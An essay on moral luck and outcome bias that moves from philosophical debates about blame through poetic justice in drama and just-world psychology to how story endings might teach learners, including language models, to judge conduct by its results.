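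The best reply is that the same reasoning applies to much more than results, as Zimmerman accepts. Suppose George kills Henry over an insult, while Georg would have killed Henrik over a similar insult but is deaf and didn't hear it. Zimmerman holds that Georg is just as blameworthy as George, although there is nothing Georg is to blame for. It follows that nearly everyone is blameworthy because of crimes they would have committed in other circumstances. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated in conditions like those of Nazi Germany, but it is hard to believe she is as guilty as someone who did.

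In 2019 David Enoch, who had argued against moral luck with Andrei Marmor in 2007, compared moral judgments with judgments of rationality. A basketball coach has to choose who takes the last shot in a tied game. We can judge her choice by the odds she had, whether or not the shot goes in. So luck in results doesn't affect every kind of evaluation, and Enoch thinks moral evaluation can work the same way. He adds that we care about such evaluations because they help us predict what people will do, and one result is a poor guide to that. Critics reply that people do predict from results, and that blame may have other functions for which results matter. But Enoch's comparison is persuasive even without the point about prediction. If a missed shot doesn't make the coach's choice worse, his opponents need to explain why a drowning makes the captain's choice worse.

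Matt Talbert (2024) points out an odd consequence of letting results count toward blame. Two assassins shoot the same man. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him, and in another it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which version is the one where each assassin contributed more to the death. If blame depended on how much each contributed, we would have to settle that dispute before deciding how blameworthy they were. Talbert finds this implausible, since a philosopher who changes her mind about causation has learned nothing new about how wicked the assassins are.

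### The case for resultant moral luck

Michael Moore begins with feelings that most people have and trust. They resent a person who harmed them more than they resent one who nearly did, and they feel guiltier for causing harm than for nearly causing it. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks the control principle attracts people because they confuse it with a more sensible idea. When they excuse someone on grounds of luck, they usually mean that something freakish happened, such as a gale blowing a bullet off course. A gunman who hits the man he aimed at hasn't been lucky in that sense, even though he didn't control the wind.

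Opponents can explain the same feelings differently. Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even when one isn't strictly responsible for them. She compares it to generosity, because both involve giving more than justice requires. On her view, the driver who killed a child should feel worse and offer more than the driver who didn't, and observers can easily mistake this for his deserving more blame. Darren Domsky objects that this doesn't explain why we also judge the driver to be more to blame, in addition to wanting him to blame himself more.

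Margaret Urban Walker argues that we wouldn't want to live among people who took responsibility only for what they controlled. When a friend falls ill, a dependable person accepts that she has to help, although she didn't choose the illness or its timing. Much of caring for people and cleaning up after mishaps depends on this attitude. But someone who rejects resultant luck can accept most of what Walker says, because people can have duties to help their friends and to reduce the risks they impose on others without becoming more blameworthy when a risk turns out badly.

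Many philosophers deny that luck in results affects how blameworthy someone is but accept that luck in circumstances does. Robert Hartman argues that this position is unstable. He imagines three people who each plan a murder and have one chance to fire. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman thinks that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only her allergies stopped her. He argues that if luck can reduce Sneezy's blame, it should also be able to make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

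The usual reply is that Sneezy and Off-Target seem equally blameworthy, since both were fully committed to murder. Luck in circumstances is more convincing in the case of the man who left for Argentina. But he never formed a plan to murder, so his case is little help in judging Off-Target and Bulls-Eye, who formed the same plan and carried out the same act. Hartman's challenge still has some force, because anyone who rejects only resultant luck needs a principled reason to stop there. Defenders of resultant luck, in turn, have not made clear how a result changes what someone deserves.

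Michael Otsuka defends a more limited form of moral luck. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame entirely. A driver who chooses to drive recklessly takes a gamble he could have declined, so he may deserve more blame if he kills a dog than if he gets home safely. A careful driver who hits a dog took no such gamble and deserves no blame.

### Punishing people for results

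A society might have good reasons to punish people by results even if the two drivers deserve the same. Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman defend this practice as a way of teaching people to take care. A parent can see spilled milk but often can't tell how careful the child was. A penalty for the spill gives the child a reason to find out what would have prevented it.

The invented ferry figures show when such penalties should work. Skipping the check raises the captain's chance of sinking, and so of being penalised, by 0.00099 per crossing. If she values the ten minutes at £10, a fine of just over £10,000 for any sinking gives her reason to do the check even when nobody is watching. But she has to know the odds, because most of the careless crossings she experiences will end safely. Punishing results is a better way to teach care when bad results are common, as spills are when children handle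 milk.

Henning Jensen gave a different practical defence in 1984. He thought the two negligent drivers were equally culpable. But everyone takes some risks, he argued, and blaming people fully for each one would set a standard nobody could live by. He also argued that punishing those who do cause harm, or making them pay compensation, helps restore their moral standing.

A judge could accept these arguments and still believe that the unlucky driver deserves no more blame than the lucky one. The judge could even fine a careful captain after a freak accident, to keep the rule simple, and tell her she had done nothing wrong.

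### The best act and the best bet

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on its consequences, but they don't all judge by results. They disagree about whether to count the consequences that actually follow or those that were likely on the evidence.

Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) quotes in full a 1991 example from Frank Jackson that shows why this matters. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which.

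*Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (Feldman 2006) gives a version of the case in which the safe drug is certain to work. The values are arbitrary, with 100 for a perfect cure, 75 for the safe drug, −50 for no treatment and −100 for death. With Jackson's labels, and with B and C equally likely to be the cure, the figures are as follows.

| Jill's choice | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
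|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| No treatment | −50 | −50 | −50 |

The expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. For drug B, that is 0.5 × 100 plus 0.5 × −100, which is zero.

Suppose B is the cure. Objectivists, who think the right act is the one that would actually turn out best, say Jill ought to prescribe B. Prospectivists, who think the right act is the best one given the evidence, say she ought to prescribe A. Jackson's case is awkward for objectivists because Jill knows in advance that A can't be the best drug. By their standard, prescribing it is certain to be wrong, yet it is the only drug a sensible physician would prescribe. If she tried to maximise her chance of doing the objectively right thing, she would pick B or C and have an even chance of killing John.

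Better evidence could change the answer. If *p* is the probability that B is the cure, the expected value of B is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which exceeds 75 only when *p* is greater than 0.875. That threshold is still recklessly low for a skin complaint, because Feldman sets death at −100, only as bad as a perfect cure is good. If death counts as −10,000, B is the better bet only if Jill is more than 99.75 per cent sure that it is the cure.

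Suppose Jill prescribes B on a whim and John recovers. Someone who judges by results will think she did well. An objectivist will agree that she gave him the right drug, but can still blame her for risking his life. Feldman discusses a proposal of this kind by Mark Timmons, in which the right act is the one that would actually turn out best, but people avoid blame by choosing the act with the highest expected value.

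Feldman doubts that expected value gives people practical guidance. A real physician in the United States could choose from at least 24,000 prescription drugs, each choice could lead to thousands of outcomes, and she would need a value and a probability for every one. This is a serious objection to a decision procedure that requires all those calculations, but it doesn't justify judging Jill by John's recovery, which she couldn't have predicted either.

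Mason argues for prospectivism but accepts that people sometimes have good reason to use "right" in the objective sense. If Jill later discovers that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may naturally say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. The discovery will help her treat her next patient, but it doesn't show that playing safe with John was a mistake.

Judging an act by the objective standard also requires knowing how the alternatives would have turned out, because an act is objectively wrong only if one of them would have turned out better. When the careful captain shuts the hatch and later hits a container, an objectivist has to ask what would have happened if she had skipped the check. The ferry might have passed the spot ten minutes earlier and missed the container, or it might have sunk because of the open hatch. Readers who know only the actual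 ending usually can't tell which would have happened.

People who aren't consequentialists face the same choice of standard. Zimmerman points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that theories based on rules, rights or virtues also rank possible acts, and can do so by the facts, by the agent's beliefs or by the evidence. He imagines a case in which Jill should prescribe a different drug under each standard. If she asks what she ought to do, naming all three drugs doesn't help, because she can prescribe only one.

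Jackson's approach doesn't remove all luck from morality. Heydari Fard (2018) objects in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* that Jackson judges decisions partly by the agent's desires, which people don't fully control. The judgment of Jill's decision therefore still depends on what kind of person she happens to be, though no longer on which drug is the cure.

### What the two sides agree on

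Nearly all of these philosophers, including those who believe in moral luck, would refuse to blame the careful captain for hitting a container nobody could have seen. Nagel thinks that a faultless driver need not reproach himself, and Otsuka thinks that people deserve blame only if they took a risk they could have declined. Moore accepts that freakish luck shouldn't count. An objectivist may say that the check was the wrong act if leaving sooner would have saved the ship, but can still agree that the captain made a good decision given what she knew.

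Hardly any philosophers would excuse a captain who skipped a safety check just because the sea stayed calm. Those who believe in moral luck think she is less to blame than if her passengers had drowned, but they still blame her for skipping the check. Nagel adds that some acts are so risky that no outcome can justify them.

They disagree about whether she deserves more blame when her passengers do drown, whether a court should punish her more heavily, and what someone who causes harm without fault owes the victims. Williams thought such a person would normally want to make amends, but that doesn't establish a duty to do so, and the virtue Wolf describes goes beyond what justice requires. The hardest cases are gambles like Gauguin's or the Decembrists', in which success might justify a choice that nobody could justify beforehand.

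A reader who decides that the careful captain acted badly because her ferry sank is mistaken according to almost all of these views. Whether the careless captain deserves a longer sentence because people drowned is still disputed, so a reader who thinks so is taking a side.

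## Just-world plots and why stories reward virtue

The philosophers' dispute about the two truck drivers can't arise in a just-world plot, because nobody careless gets home safely. The traditional name for such plots is poetic justice, which the literary scholar M. H. Abrams defined as the distribution of earthly rewards and punishments, by the end of a work, in proportion to each character's virtue or vice. Fishelov (2015), in *Poetic (In-)Justice in Comedy*, quotes this definition and shows how easily people mistake other kinds of ending for a just one. In *Twelfth Night*, Sir Toby Belch lives off his niece and gets drinking money from a foolish knight by letting him believe that she might marry him. Sir Toby ends the play married to the clever Maria, while Malvolio, the pompous steward who objects to the drinking, is humiliated. Fishelov argues that comedies reward whoever is on the young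 lovers' side and punish whoever gets in their way, even a father who only wants his daughter to be well provided for. Audiences still leave thinking that everyone got what they deserved.

A story can also have a moral without having a just-world plot. In one of Aesop's fables, a wolf accuses a lamb of one offence after another, the lamb disproves every charge, and the wolf eats it anyway. The moral is that a tyrant can always find an excuse. Readers aren't meant to approve of the wolf, even though he gets what he wants.

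A narrator who judges by results is a separate hazard from a just-world plot. Suppose the careful captain hits the drifting container, and the narrator remarks that she should have known better than to sail. The narrator is showing outcome bias, though the plot is plainly unjust. The narrator of a just-world plot needn't make this mistake, and may praise the captain, before anyone knows how the crossing will end, for going below.

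### Plato and Aristotle

In Book III of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates discusses which stories the future guardians of an ideal city should hear. He says poets are badly wrong about human life when they claim that many unjust people are happy and many just people miserable, or that injustice benefits people if nobody finds out. He would forbid these claims and have poets say the opposite, but he postpones the ruling because he and his friends haven't yet shown that justice benefits a just person. Plato objects that the poets' stories are false, and he thinks the stories children hear shape their characters.

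Later critics traced poetic justice back to this passage, but Plato was talking about happiness, which he didn't equate with good fortune. In the *Laws* he wants poets to say that a just man is happy whether he is rich or poor, and that an unjust man is wretched even if he is richer than Midas. A poet could follow that rule and still write a story in which the careful captain drowns.

Aristotle thought a tragedy should arouse pity and fear in its audience. In chapter 13 of the *Poetics*, he says that people pity undeserved misfortune and fear for someone like themselves. A villain's downfall is satisfying but arouses neither emotion, while the downfall of a thoroughly good man is merely shocking. The best tragic hero is morally between the two and is ruined by a serious mistake.

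Aristotle gives second place to plots with a double ending, like that of the *Odyssey*, in which the better characters end well and the worse ones badly. Some people rank these plots first, he says, but only because audiences are weak and poets write what audiences want. He thinks the pleasure they give belongs more to comedy than to tragedy.

### Rymer, Addison and the two endings of King Lear

The phrase "poetical justice" comes from the English critic Thomas Rymer, who used it in *The Tragedies of the Last Age* (1677) to condemn the playwrights of previous generations. Quinlan's *Poetic Justice in the Drama* (1912) traces Rymer's view partly to René Rapin, a French Jesuit whose work Rymer had translated. Rapin thought tragedy should teach people that vice never escapes punishment. His example was Aegisthus, the murderer in Sophocles' *Electra*, who benefits from his crime for ten years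 before he is punished.

Rymer knew that in history the righteous and the wicked often come to the same end, and he thought this was why a poet shouldn't copy history. He considered past events an imperfect guide to eternal truths, and he believed that the sight of virtue oppressed perplexed wise people and gave atheists an argument against Providence. He also thought a playwright couldn't leave the punishment to the afterlife, because poets "are not to be trusted for an Hell behind the scenes". Rymer therefore wanted audiences to expect that people get what they deserve, an expectation that could mislead someone learning about the world from stories.

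The essayist Joseph Addison led the opposition to the rule of poetic justice. In *Spectator* No. 40 (1711), he called it a "ridiculous Doctrine" and observed that good and evil "happen alike to all Men on this side the Grave". His main argument was that a virtuous hero's troubles make little impression on an audience that knows he will have everything he wants by the last act. Addison also thought that more of the successful English tragedies ended unhappily, *Othello* among them. But he admitted that some very good ones ended happily, and said he objected only to making happy endings compulsory.

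The critic John Dennis replied sarcastically that the rule came from "a certain modern critic, who lived above two thousand years ago". He meant Aristotle, and relied on the passage about the double ending. Quinlan reports that most later scholars disagree with Dennis. Aristotle's comment about weak audiences also makes it hard to read the passage as a recommendation.

Addison's list of fine unhappy plays included *King Lear*, "as Shakespear wrote it". In Shakespeare's ending, a captain hangs Cordelia, the daughter who refused to flatter her father, and Lear dies over her body. Nahum Tate had rewritten the play in 1681 so that Lear gets his kingdom back and Cordelia is betrothed to Edgar, another good character. Tate's version ends with the moral that "truth and virtue shall at last succeed". The introduction to a 1900 edition of *King Lear* quotes his explanation that he had added a love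 story to make the characters' behaviour more believable, and that this forced him to let the innocent succeed. That reason has little to do with Providence. The change worried him until he saw that audiences liked it. Addison thought the play had lost half its beauty, but theatres performed versions of Tate's text for about a century and a half.

Samuel Johnson took Tate's side when he edited Shakespeare in 1765. In his closing comment on *King Lear*, reprinted in *Notes to Shakespeare, Volume III*, he accepts that a play in which the wicked prosper and the virtuous fail may be good, because life is often like that. But he argues that people naturally love justice, so he can't see why justice should make a play worse, and he expects audiences to leave happier when virtue wins. He adds that Cordelia's death once shocked him so much that he wasn't sure he had reread the last scenes until he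 had to edit them. According to a record of readers' experiences at Dalhousie University, the historian Macaulay wrote in the margin that Johnson was talking nonsense, and asked whether Lear, after all he had suffered, was "to live happily ever after, as the story-books say".

In *Shakespearean Tragedy* (1905), Bradley wrote that every one of Shakespeare's tragedies contradicts Tate's moral. But he took Johnson's feeling seriously, and suspected that many readers who despise Tate's version privately wish Lear and Cordelia could escape once the villains are dead. Aristotle, Tate, Johnson and Bradley disagreed about what makes a good play, but they all believed that audiences want the good characters to win.

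### Why audiences enjoy just endings

The psychologist Dolf Zillmann tried to explain this preference. In his disposition theory, enjoyment of a story builds up in steps:

1. Viewers watch what the characters do and keep judging whether it is right.
2. They come to like characters whose conduct they approve of and to dislike the others.
3. They hope that the characters they like will do well and fear that they won't. For characters they dislike, the hopes and fears are reversed.
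4. They enjoy the ending more when a character they like benefits or one they dislike suffers, and less when it goes the other way.
5. They also consider whether the reward or punishment fits. A penalty that seems far too harsh or too mild spoils some of the pleasure.

If the theory is right, just-world plots could persist even if no writer believed in Providence and no viewer thought life was fair, because writers who want an audience would keep writing them, as Tate did. The third step is also compatible with Addison's complaint. A hero's troubles are gripping only while viewers can still fear for him, so a popular writer has to keep a just ending in doubt for as long as possible and then provide it.

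The comedies Fishelov discusses suggest that the first two steps can happen in the opposite order. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Bassanio has already failed to repay one loan from his friend Antonio when he asks for another to court an heiress. Audiences forgive him because he is the young lover and they want to see him marry. If viewers can like a character first and then overlook his faults, an ending that rewards him will feel just even though he has done little to earn it.

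The best-known experiment on the fifth step is a 1975 study by Zillmann and Jennings Bryant, which Lewis (2012) describes and repeats in *Understanding Developmental Differences in the Appeal of Narratives*. In the story, a bad prince locks a good prince in a dungeon to take the good prince's half of the kingdom. The good prince escapes and either forgives his enemy and shares the kingdom, banishes him and threatens him with the dungeon, or has him tied up and driven out on pain of death. Each child saw one ending. The seven- and eight-year-olds liked the middle ending best and thought the harshest one went too far, while the four-year-olds liked the harshest one best.

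Zillmann and Bryant explained the difference using Jean Piaget's account of how children's moral thinking develops. On this account, older children can weigh a punishment against a crime, while younger ones judge how bad the crime was by how severe the punishment is, so a harsher punishment seems more just to them. If so, the four-year-olds were inferring how guilty the character was from how the story ended.

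Lewis's results were different. About 305 children in Michigan watched a recreated version of the story, and both age groups liked the forgiving ending best. On a five-point scale of smiling and frowning faces, the older children rated it 0.66 higher than the middle ending and 0.93 higher than the harsh one. The younger children's gaps were 0.65 and 0.68. Lewis had added an earlier scene in which the princes' mother teaches them about either kindness or fairness, which might have influenced the ratings, but children rated the forgiving ending highest whichever lesson they saw. They also tended to think the bad prince had been punished too much.

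Children may not want villains to suffer very much. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which children rated their pleasure at a character's misfortune from 0 to 8. Even for a morally bad character, average pleasure never rose above 2.37, while average sympathy was always above 5. The children took almost no pleasure in a good character's misfortune, which fits disposition theory better than their response to the bad character does. Some children found the questions confusing.

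The two experiments about the princes measured how much punishment children want for a villain, and their results conflict. Neither included an ending in which the good prince stays in the dungeon, so neither tested the more basic claim that children want to see virtue rewarded. Lewis mentions one study with adults that comes closer to testing it. When a caring character suffered for her good conduct, participants took longer to rate the story. The researchers thought this was because the ending set participants' concern for her against their sense of fairness.

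### From suffering to guilt

Melvin Lerner proposed that people need to believe in a just world, apart from what they enjoy in stories. To plan anything, they have to assume that doing the right things will generally get them what they want. Seeing an innocent person suffer for no reason threatens this belief, because it means they could suffer the same way. They can protect the belief by deciding that the victim deserved it.

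Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, tested this on 72 women studying psychology. In small groups, the students met a young woman who seemed to be a fellow student, then watched her on a television monitor for ten minutes as she tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables. She appeared to receive a painful electric shock for each mistake, but she was acting and the students were watching a recording. The researchers chose a task at which anyone would make mistakes so that she would not seem to blame for the shocks.

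Afterwards the students rated the victim on fifteen scales, such as likable or unlikable and mature or immature, for a total between 15 and 135. The researchers then subtracted the total each student had given herself, so a score of zero meant that the student found the victim as attractive a person as herself. The groups differed in what they believed about the victim's situation.

| What the students believed | Average score |
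|---|---|
| They had voted to move her to a session in which she would earn money, and the vote had passed | −5.07 |
| They were watching a recording from the past, and she was now fine | −11.10 |
| The experiment was over | −12.85 |
| They had voted, but did not know the result | −25.18 |
| She was about to face a second session of shocks | −25.78 |
| She had agreed to the shocks for the students' sake, so that they could get course credit | −34.00 |

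Students who expected the victim to receive more shocks and could not prevent them rated her about twenty points lower than students who knew she would be paid instead. Voting to help her changed their ratings only if they learned that the vote had succeeded. They rated the victim most harshly when she had volunteered to suffer for them, although people usually say they admire that sort of sacrifice.

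The students' written comments showed a similar pattern. Those who criticised the experiment gave the victim an average score of −5.16, and those who wrote something favourable about it gave her −24.35. Lerner and Simmons thought that students resolved the conflict by condemning either the situation or the victim. But each group had only nine to fourteen students. The theory predicts a gap between students who expected more shocks and those who thought the experiment was over, but the thirteen-point gap between them was not statistically reliable. On a second measure of attractiveness, the low rating of the self-sacrificing victim wasn't reliable either.

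On Lerner's account, the students who rated the victim lower were inferring her character from her suffering. This inference is reliable in a just-world plot. Suppose that half the characters in a collection of stories are good, that 95 per cent of the good ones end well, and that 95 per cent of the bad ones end badly. A reader who knows only that a character ended badly can be 95 per cent sure that the character was bad. If both figures were 55 per cent in real life, the same inference would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

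Lerner (1980) expected people to explain a victim's suffering first by something she did or failed to do and, if they found nothing, by a defect in her character. People can also infer merit from good fortune. In an earlier experiment by Lerner, chance alone decided which of two workers got paid, and observers persuaded themselves that the paid worker had done the better job. Rubin and Peplau's *Who Believes in a Just World* quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman's observation that people may treat a disability as a just punishment for something the disabled person or their family did.

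Literary critics have reasoned in this way too. Quinlan cites Denton Snider, an American commentator who believed that Shakespeare's tragedies were just. Othello murders Desdemona because he wrongly thinks she has been unfaithful. Snider needed a reason why she should die, so he decided that her offence was marrying a man of another race. Even a contributor to The Spectator's *No. 548* (1712), who preferred tragedies in which a mostly virtuous man is ruined, argued that the best of men "has Vices enough" to justify any misery that befalls him, reasoning that lets a critic find poetic justice in any ending.

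Later research suggests that the effect Lerner and Simmons found is real but usually small. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 studies with 5,947 participants and found that people rated innocent victims slightly more harshly when the injustice was greater (d = 0.15, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.27). The effect was larger in older studies and in those with more upsetting material, such as apparently live video of someone in pain. Two new experiments supported the idea that more vivid suffering leads people to think worse of the victim. The average may still be too high, because it would fall to 0.04 if researchers were moderately more likely to publish studies that found the effect. Dawtry and colleagues doubt that the bias was so one-sided, since many of the included studies were unpublished or found nothing.

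It is doubtful that readers of fiction look down on unlucky characters for the reason Lerner gave. Earlier researchers found that observers who knew the shocked woman was acting didn't think less of her. Dawtry and colleagues asked people to rank nine ways of learning about someone's suffering by emotional impact, and fictional films and plain written descriptions came near the bottom. Johnson was badly shaken by Cordelia's death, but he blamed Shakespeare for it and never suggested that she deserved to die. The students who criticised the experiment reacted in a similar way. None of this settles whether years of just-world plots make people more willing to blame real victims.

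### How common just-world plots are

Rymer demanded poetic justice because he couldn't find enough of it in English plays, so his rule isn't evidence that most stories followed it. There are still no good counts of how many do. A useful count would sample stories in proportion to the size of their audience, rate the main characters' conduct, and record what happens to them. The raters would have to judge the conduct before seeing the ending, or outcome bias would make the plots look more just than they are. Genre could also mislead them, since audiences think Sir Toby got what he deserved.

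The closest thing to a count concerns professional wrestling, a scripted contest between heroes and villains that hundreds of thousands of American children watched each week in the early 2000s. Lachlan et al. (2009) analysed the violence in televised shows and found that most violent exchanges were over-retributive, meaning that the revenge went beyond the provocation. Outside the matches, wrestlers, including popular ones, routinely started fights for reasons that most people would consider unacceptable. These findings fit poorly with poetic justice, but the study measured individual clashes, not how characters' stories ended, and it covers only one unusual kind of entertainment.

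Without counts, the best check is to look at kinds of fiction known for unfairness, of which tragedy is the oldest. Fishelov says that tragic heroes almost always suffer more than they deserve, because the audience's pity depends on it. But the villains usually suffer as well. Shakespeare often punishes vice without rewarding virtue. Edmund, Goneril and Regan all die in *King Lear*, and Macbeth is beheaded.

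Naturalist novelists tried to explain their characters' fates by heredity and surroundings rather than by what the characters deserved. In Zola's *L'Assommoir* (1877), Gervaise is a hard-working laundress whose decline begins when her husband falls off a roof. In war fiction, survival often depends even less on conduct. Paul Bäumer, the narrator of Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* (1929), survives until October 1918, then dies on a day so quiet that the army has nothing to report.

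Film noir, the bleak crime cinema of the 1940s and 1950s, is a weaker counterexample to just-world plots than its reputation suggests, because Hollywood's Production Code made it hard to show criminals going unpunished. The studios enforced the Code from 1934 and abandoned it in 1968. The murderous lovers in *Double Indemnity* (1944) end up shooting each other. In *Scarlet Street* (1945), the state executes the wrong man, but guilt drives the real killer half mad. In *Chinatown* (1974), made after the Code ended, a rich man guilty of murder and incest goes free and gets everything he wanted.

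These works, some of them very widely read, show that fiction as a whole doesn't follow Rymer's rule. But they are mostly for adults, and many became famous partly because their endings were unusual. Fairy tales, children's television, romances and detective stories probably follow the rule much more closely, and they reach people earlier and in larger numbers. Stories also probably break the rule more often for good characters than for bad ones. Many good characters suffer, from the lamb to Cordelia, but far fewer bad ones prosper to the end while the audience still thinks of them as bad.

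## How story endings could teach a learner to judge by results

Fiction doesn't have to follow Rymer's rule strictly to affect how people judge. If careless characters come to grief noticeably more often than careful ones, a learner could start using the ending to tell which kind of character it has met. The argument that this is a hazard has four steps:

1. In the stories a learner meets, characters who act badly usually end badly, and characters who act well usually don't.
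2. The learner can therefore treat the ending as a sign of whether the character acted well.
3. The learner goes on doing this with real people.
4. Real results often give the wrong answer.

If all four claims are true, a learner taught ethics through stories will condemn some people who were only unlucky and approve of others who were only lucky. The argument depends on all four. Researchers have tested parts of it, but mostly with pictures, video games and false facts rather than with stories that have endings.

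### What an ending reveals about conduct

Suppose that in a collection of stories, bad conduct ends badly 80 per cent of the time and good conduct 15 per cent of the time. In ordinary life the link between conduct and outcome is weaker, say 12 per cent for bad conduct and 10 per cent for good. These rates are invented. The table covers 100 people who act badly and 100 who act well in each setting.

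| | In the stories | In ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| People who act badly and end badly | 80 | 12 |
| People who act well and end badly | 15 | 10 |
| Chance that someone who ended badly had acted badly | 84% | 55% |
| Chance that someone who ended well had acted well | 81% | 51% |
| Correct verdicts if the learner judges everyone by the result | 82.5% | 51% |

Ninety-five of the stories end badly, and 80 of those (84 per cent) are about bad conduct. In life, 12 of the 22 bad results (about 55 per cent) follow bad conduct. Judging conduct by its results therefore works well in the stories but barely better than chance in life.

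The general rule is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two rates, which is about 5.3 in the stories and 1.2 in life. Most people probably behave well most of the time, so starting from even odds overstates the chance that someone acted badly. If one person in ten acts badly, a bad result in life should raise the chance that someone did from 10 per cent to about 12. A learner still using the rates from stories would raise it to 37.

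The main weakness of the first step is that nobody knows the true rates for fiction. Tragedies and war novels lower the ratio. If good characters ended badly half the time, a bad ending would raise the chance that a character was bad from 50 to only 62 per cent. A happy ending would still be a fairly good sign, raising the chance that a character was good to 71 per cent, as long as few bad characters prospered. Readers of that kind of fiction would mostly learn to trust success too much.

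*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research, reports that stories written by language models are more uniformly cheerful than human writing, and that people find human endings more surprising and prefer them. A model trained on stories in which nearly everyone ends happily would learn to expect happy endings, but would get little practice at using them to tell good conduct from bad.

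### When the reader already knows what the character did

The figures above assume that the learner sees the ending and has to guess the conduct, but most stories show the conduct. An ideal reasoner who knows what the captain did and what she knew at the time learns nothing more about her decision from the sinking, even if results closely match conduct in the other stories. The hazard therefore arises only when a story says too little about the conduct or the learner takes a shortcut and judges by the ending.

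Fables often leave out what a character knew when he made a choice, so readers have to judge the choice by how it turned out. Suppose a farmer lends his seed corn to a stranger, and the fable doesn't say what he knew about the stranger. If the stranger returns at harvest with twice as much, the fable is about generosity, and if he never returns, it is about gullibility. A reader who draws the intended lesson has understood the fable, but she has also practised judging the farmer by something he couldn't foresee. A few hundred fables like this could make that a habit.

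A learner can also rely on the ending when it doesn't need to. Computer scientists call it shortcut learning when a system learns a rule that works on its training material and on similar tests but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to classify the shapes by where they were rather than by what they looked like.

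At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pictures didn't show which rule the researchers intended, and more pictures of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

In some sets of stories, careful conduct always ends well and careless conduct always ends badly. Suppose that in one of these stories a ferry captain skips a check and the ferry sinks. One learner condemns her because she skipped the check, and another condemns her because the ferry sank. The two learners give the same verdict on every story in the set, so testing them on more stories of this kind can't show which one judges by results. An examiner would need a story in which a careful captain's ferry sinks or a careless captain's ferry arrives safely.

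Something similar can happen when a program learns what to aim for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program generally ran past the coin to the end. The error became rarer as they put the coin in random places in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which scattering the coin across the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the program to find it anywhere.

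That is fairly encouraging, because good conduct and good endings don't always go together in real collections of stories either, as Oedipus and Cordelia show. But a coin placed at random in the last fifth of a level is usually some way short of the end, so the program met exceptions constantly. A child with one sad book on a shelf of fairy tales meets them much less often.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly, which helps to separate the thin fable from the fully told story. Applied to stories, the definition uses the conduct as the author describes it (*C*), the ending (*E*) and the correct verdict (*V*). The ending is a spurious feature if the probability of *V* given both *C* and *E* differs from its probability given *C* alone during training, but not when the learner is later in use. The fable about the seed corn can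 meet this definition, because the description leaves the verdict open and the ending helps to settle it. A fully told story doesn't, because the conduct already settles the verdict. The stars and moons don't meet it either, since shape alone gave the right answer, yet the network still relied on position, so a learner could still judge a fully told story by its ending.

Which cue a learner uses may depend on how easy each one is to pick up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that a model can favor an easily available cue over one that predicts the answer better, and that image-recognition models rely on backgrounds more than they should. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut was easier to learn when it matched the right answer more closely. A sinking is easy to notice, but judging whether a captain took reasonable care means combining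 what she knew, what the rules required and how much time she had. So a learner might well judge by endings, especially if characters in its stories reliably get what they deserve.

Few stories, however, give a language model an explicit verdict on what the characters did, whereas the network that sorted stars from moons had a correct label for each picture. Most language models also predict each token only from the text before it. If the narrator praises the captain as she goes below, the model has to predict that praise before the ferry sinks, so the sinking can't inform the prediction. An ending can only help to predict judgments that come after it, such as the villagers' reactions or a closing moral. The risk should therefore be greatest in stories built like fables, which briefly describe what someone did, then give the result and the lesson.

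### What stories contain besides an ending

Stories also describe what people wanted and noticed, and a narrator or a character may disagree with the verdict the plot seems to support. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing, so he writes a letter telling Jim's owner, Miss Watson, where Jim is. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been and tears up the letter, though he believes he will go to hell for it.

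Most readers today think Huck's decision to help Jim escape slavery is the best thing he does, although Huck thinks it is wicked. They don't base that view on the ending. Huck and Tom Sawyer stage an elaborate escape for Jim, in which Tom is shot in the leg. Tom then reveals what he knew all along, that Miss Watson had died two months earlier and freed Jim in her will. Someone who judged by results might conclude that Huck had risked his soul for nothing.

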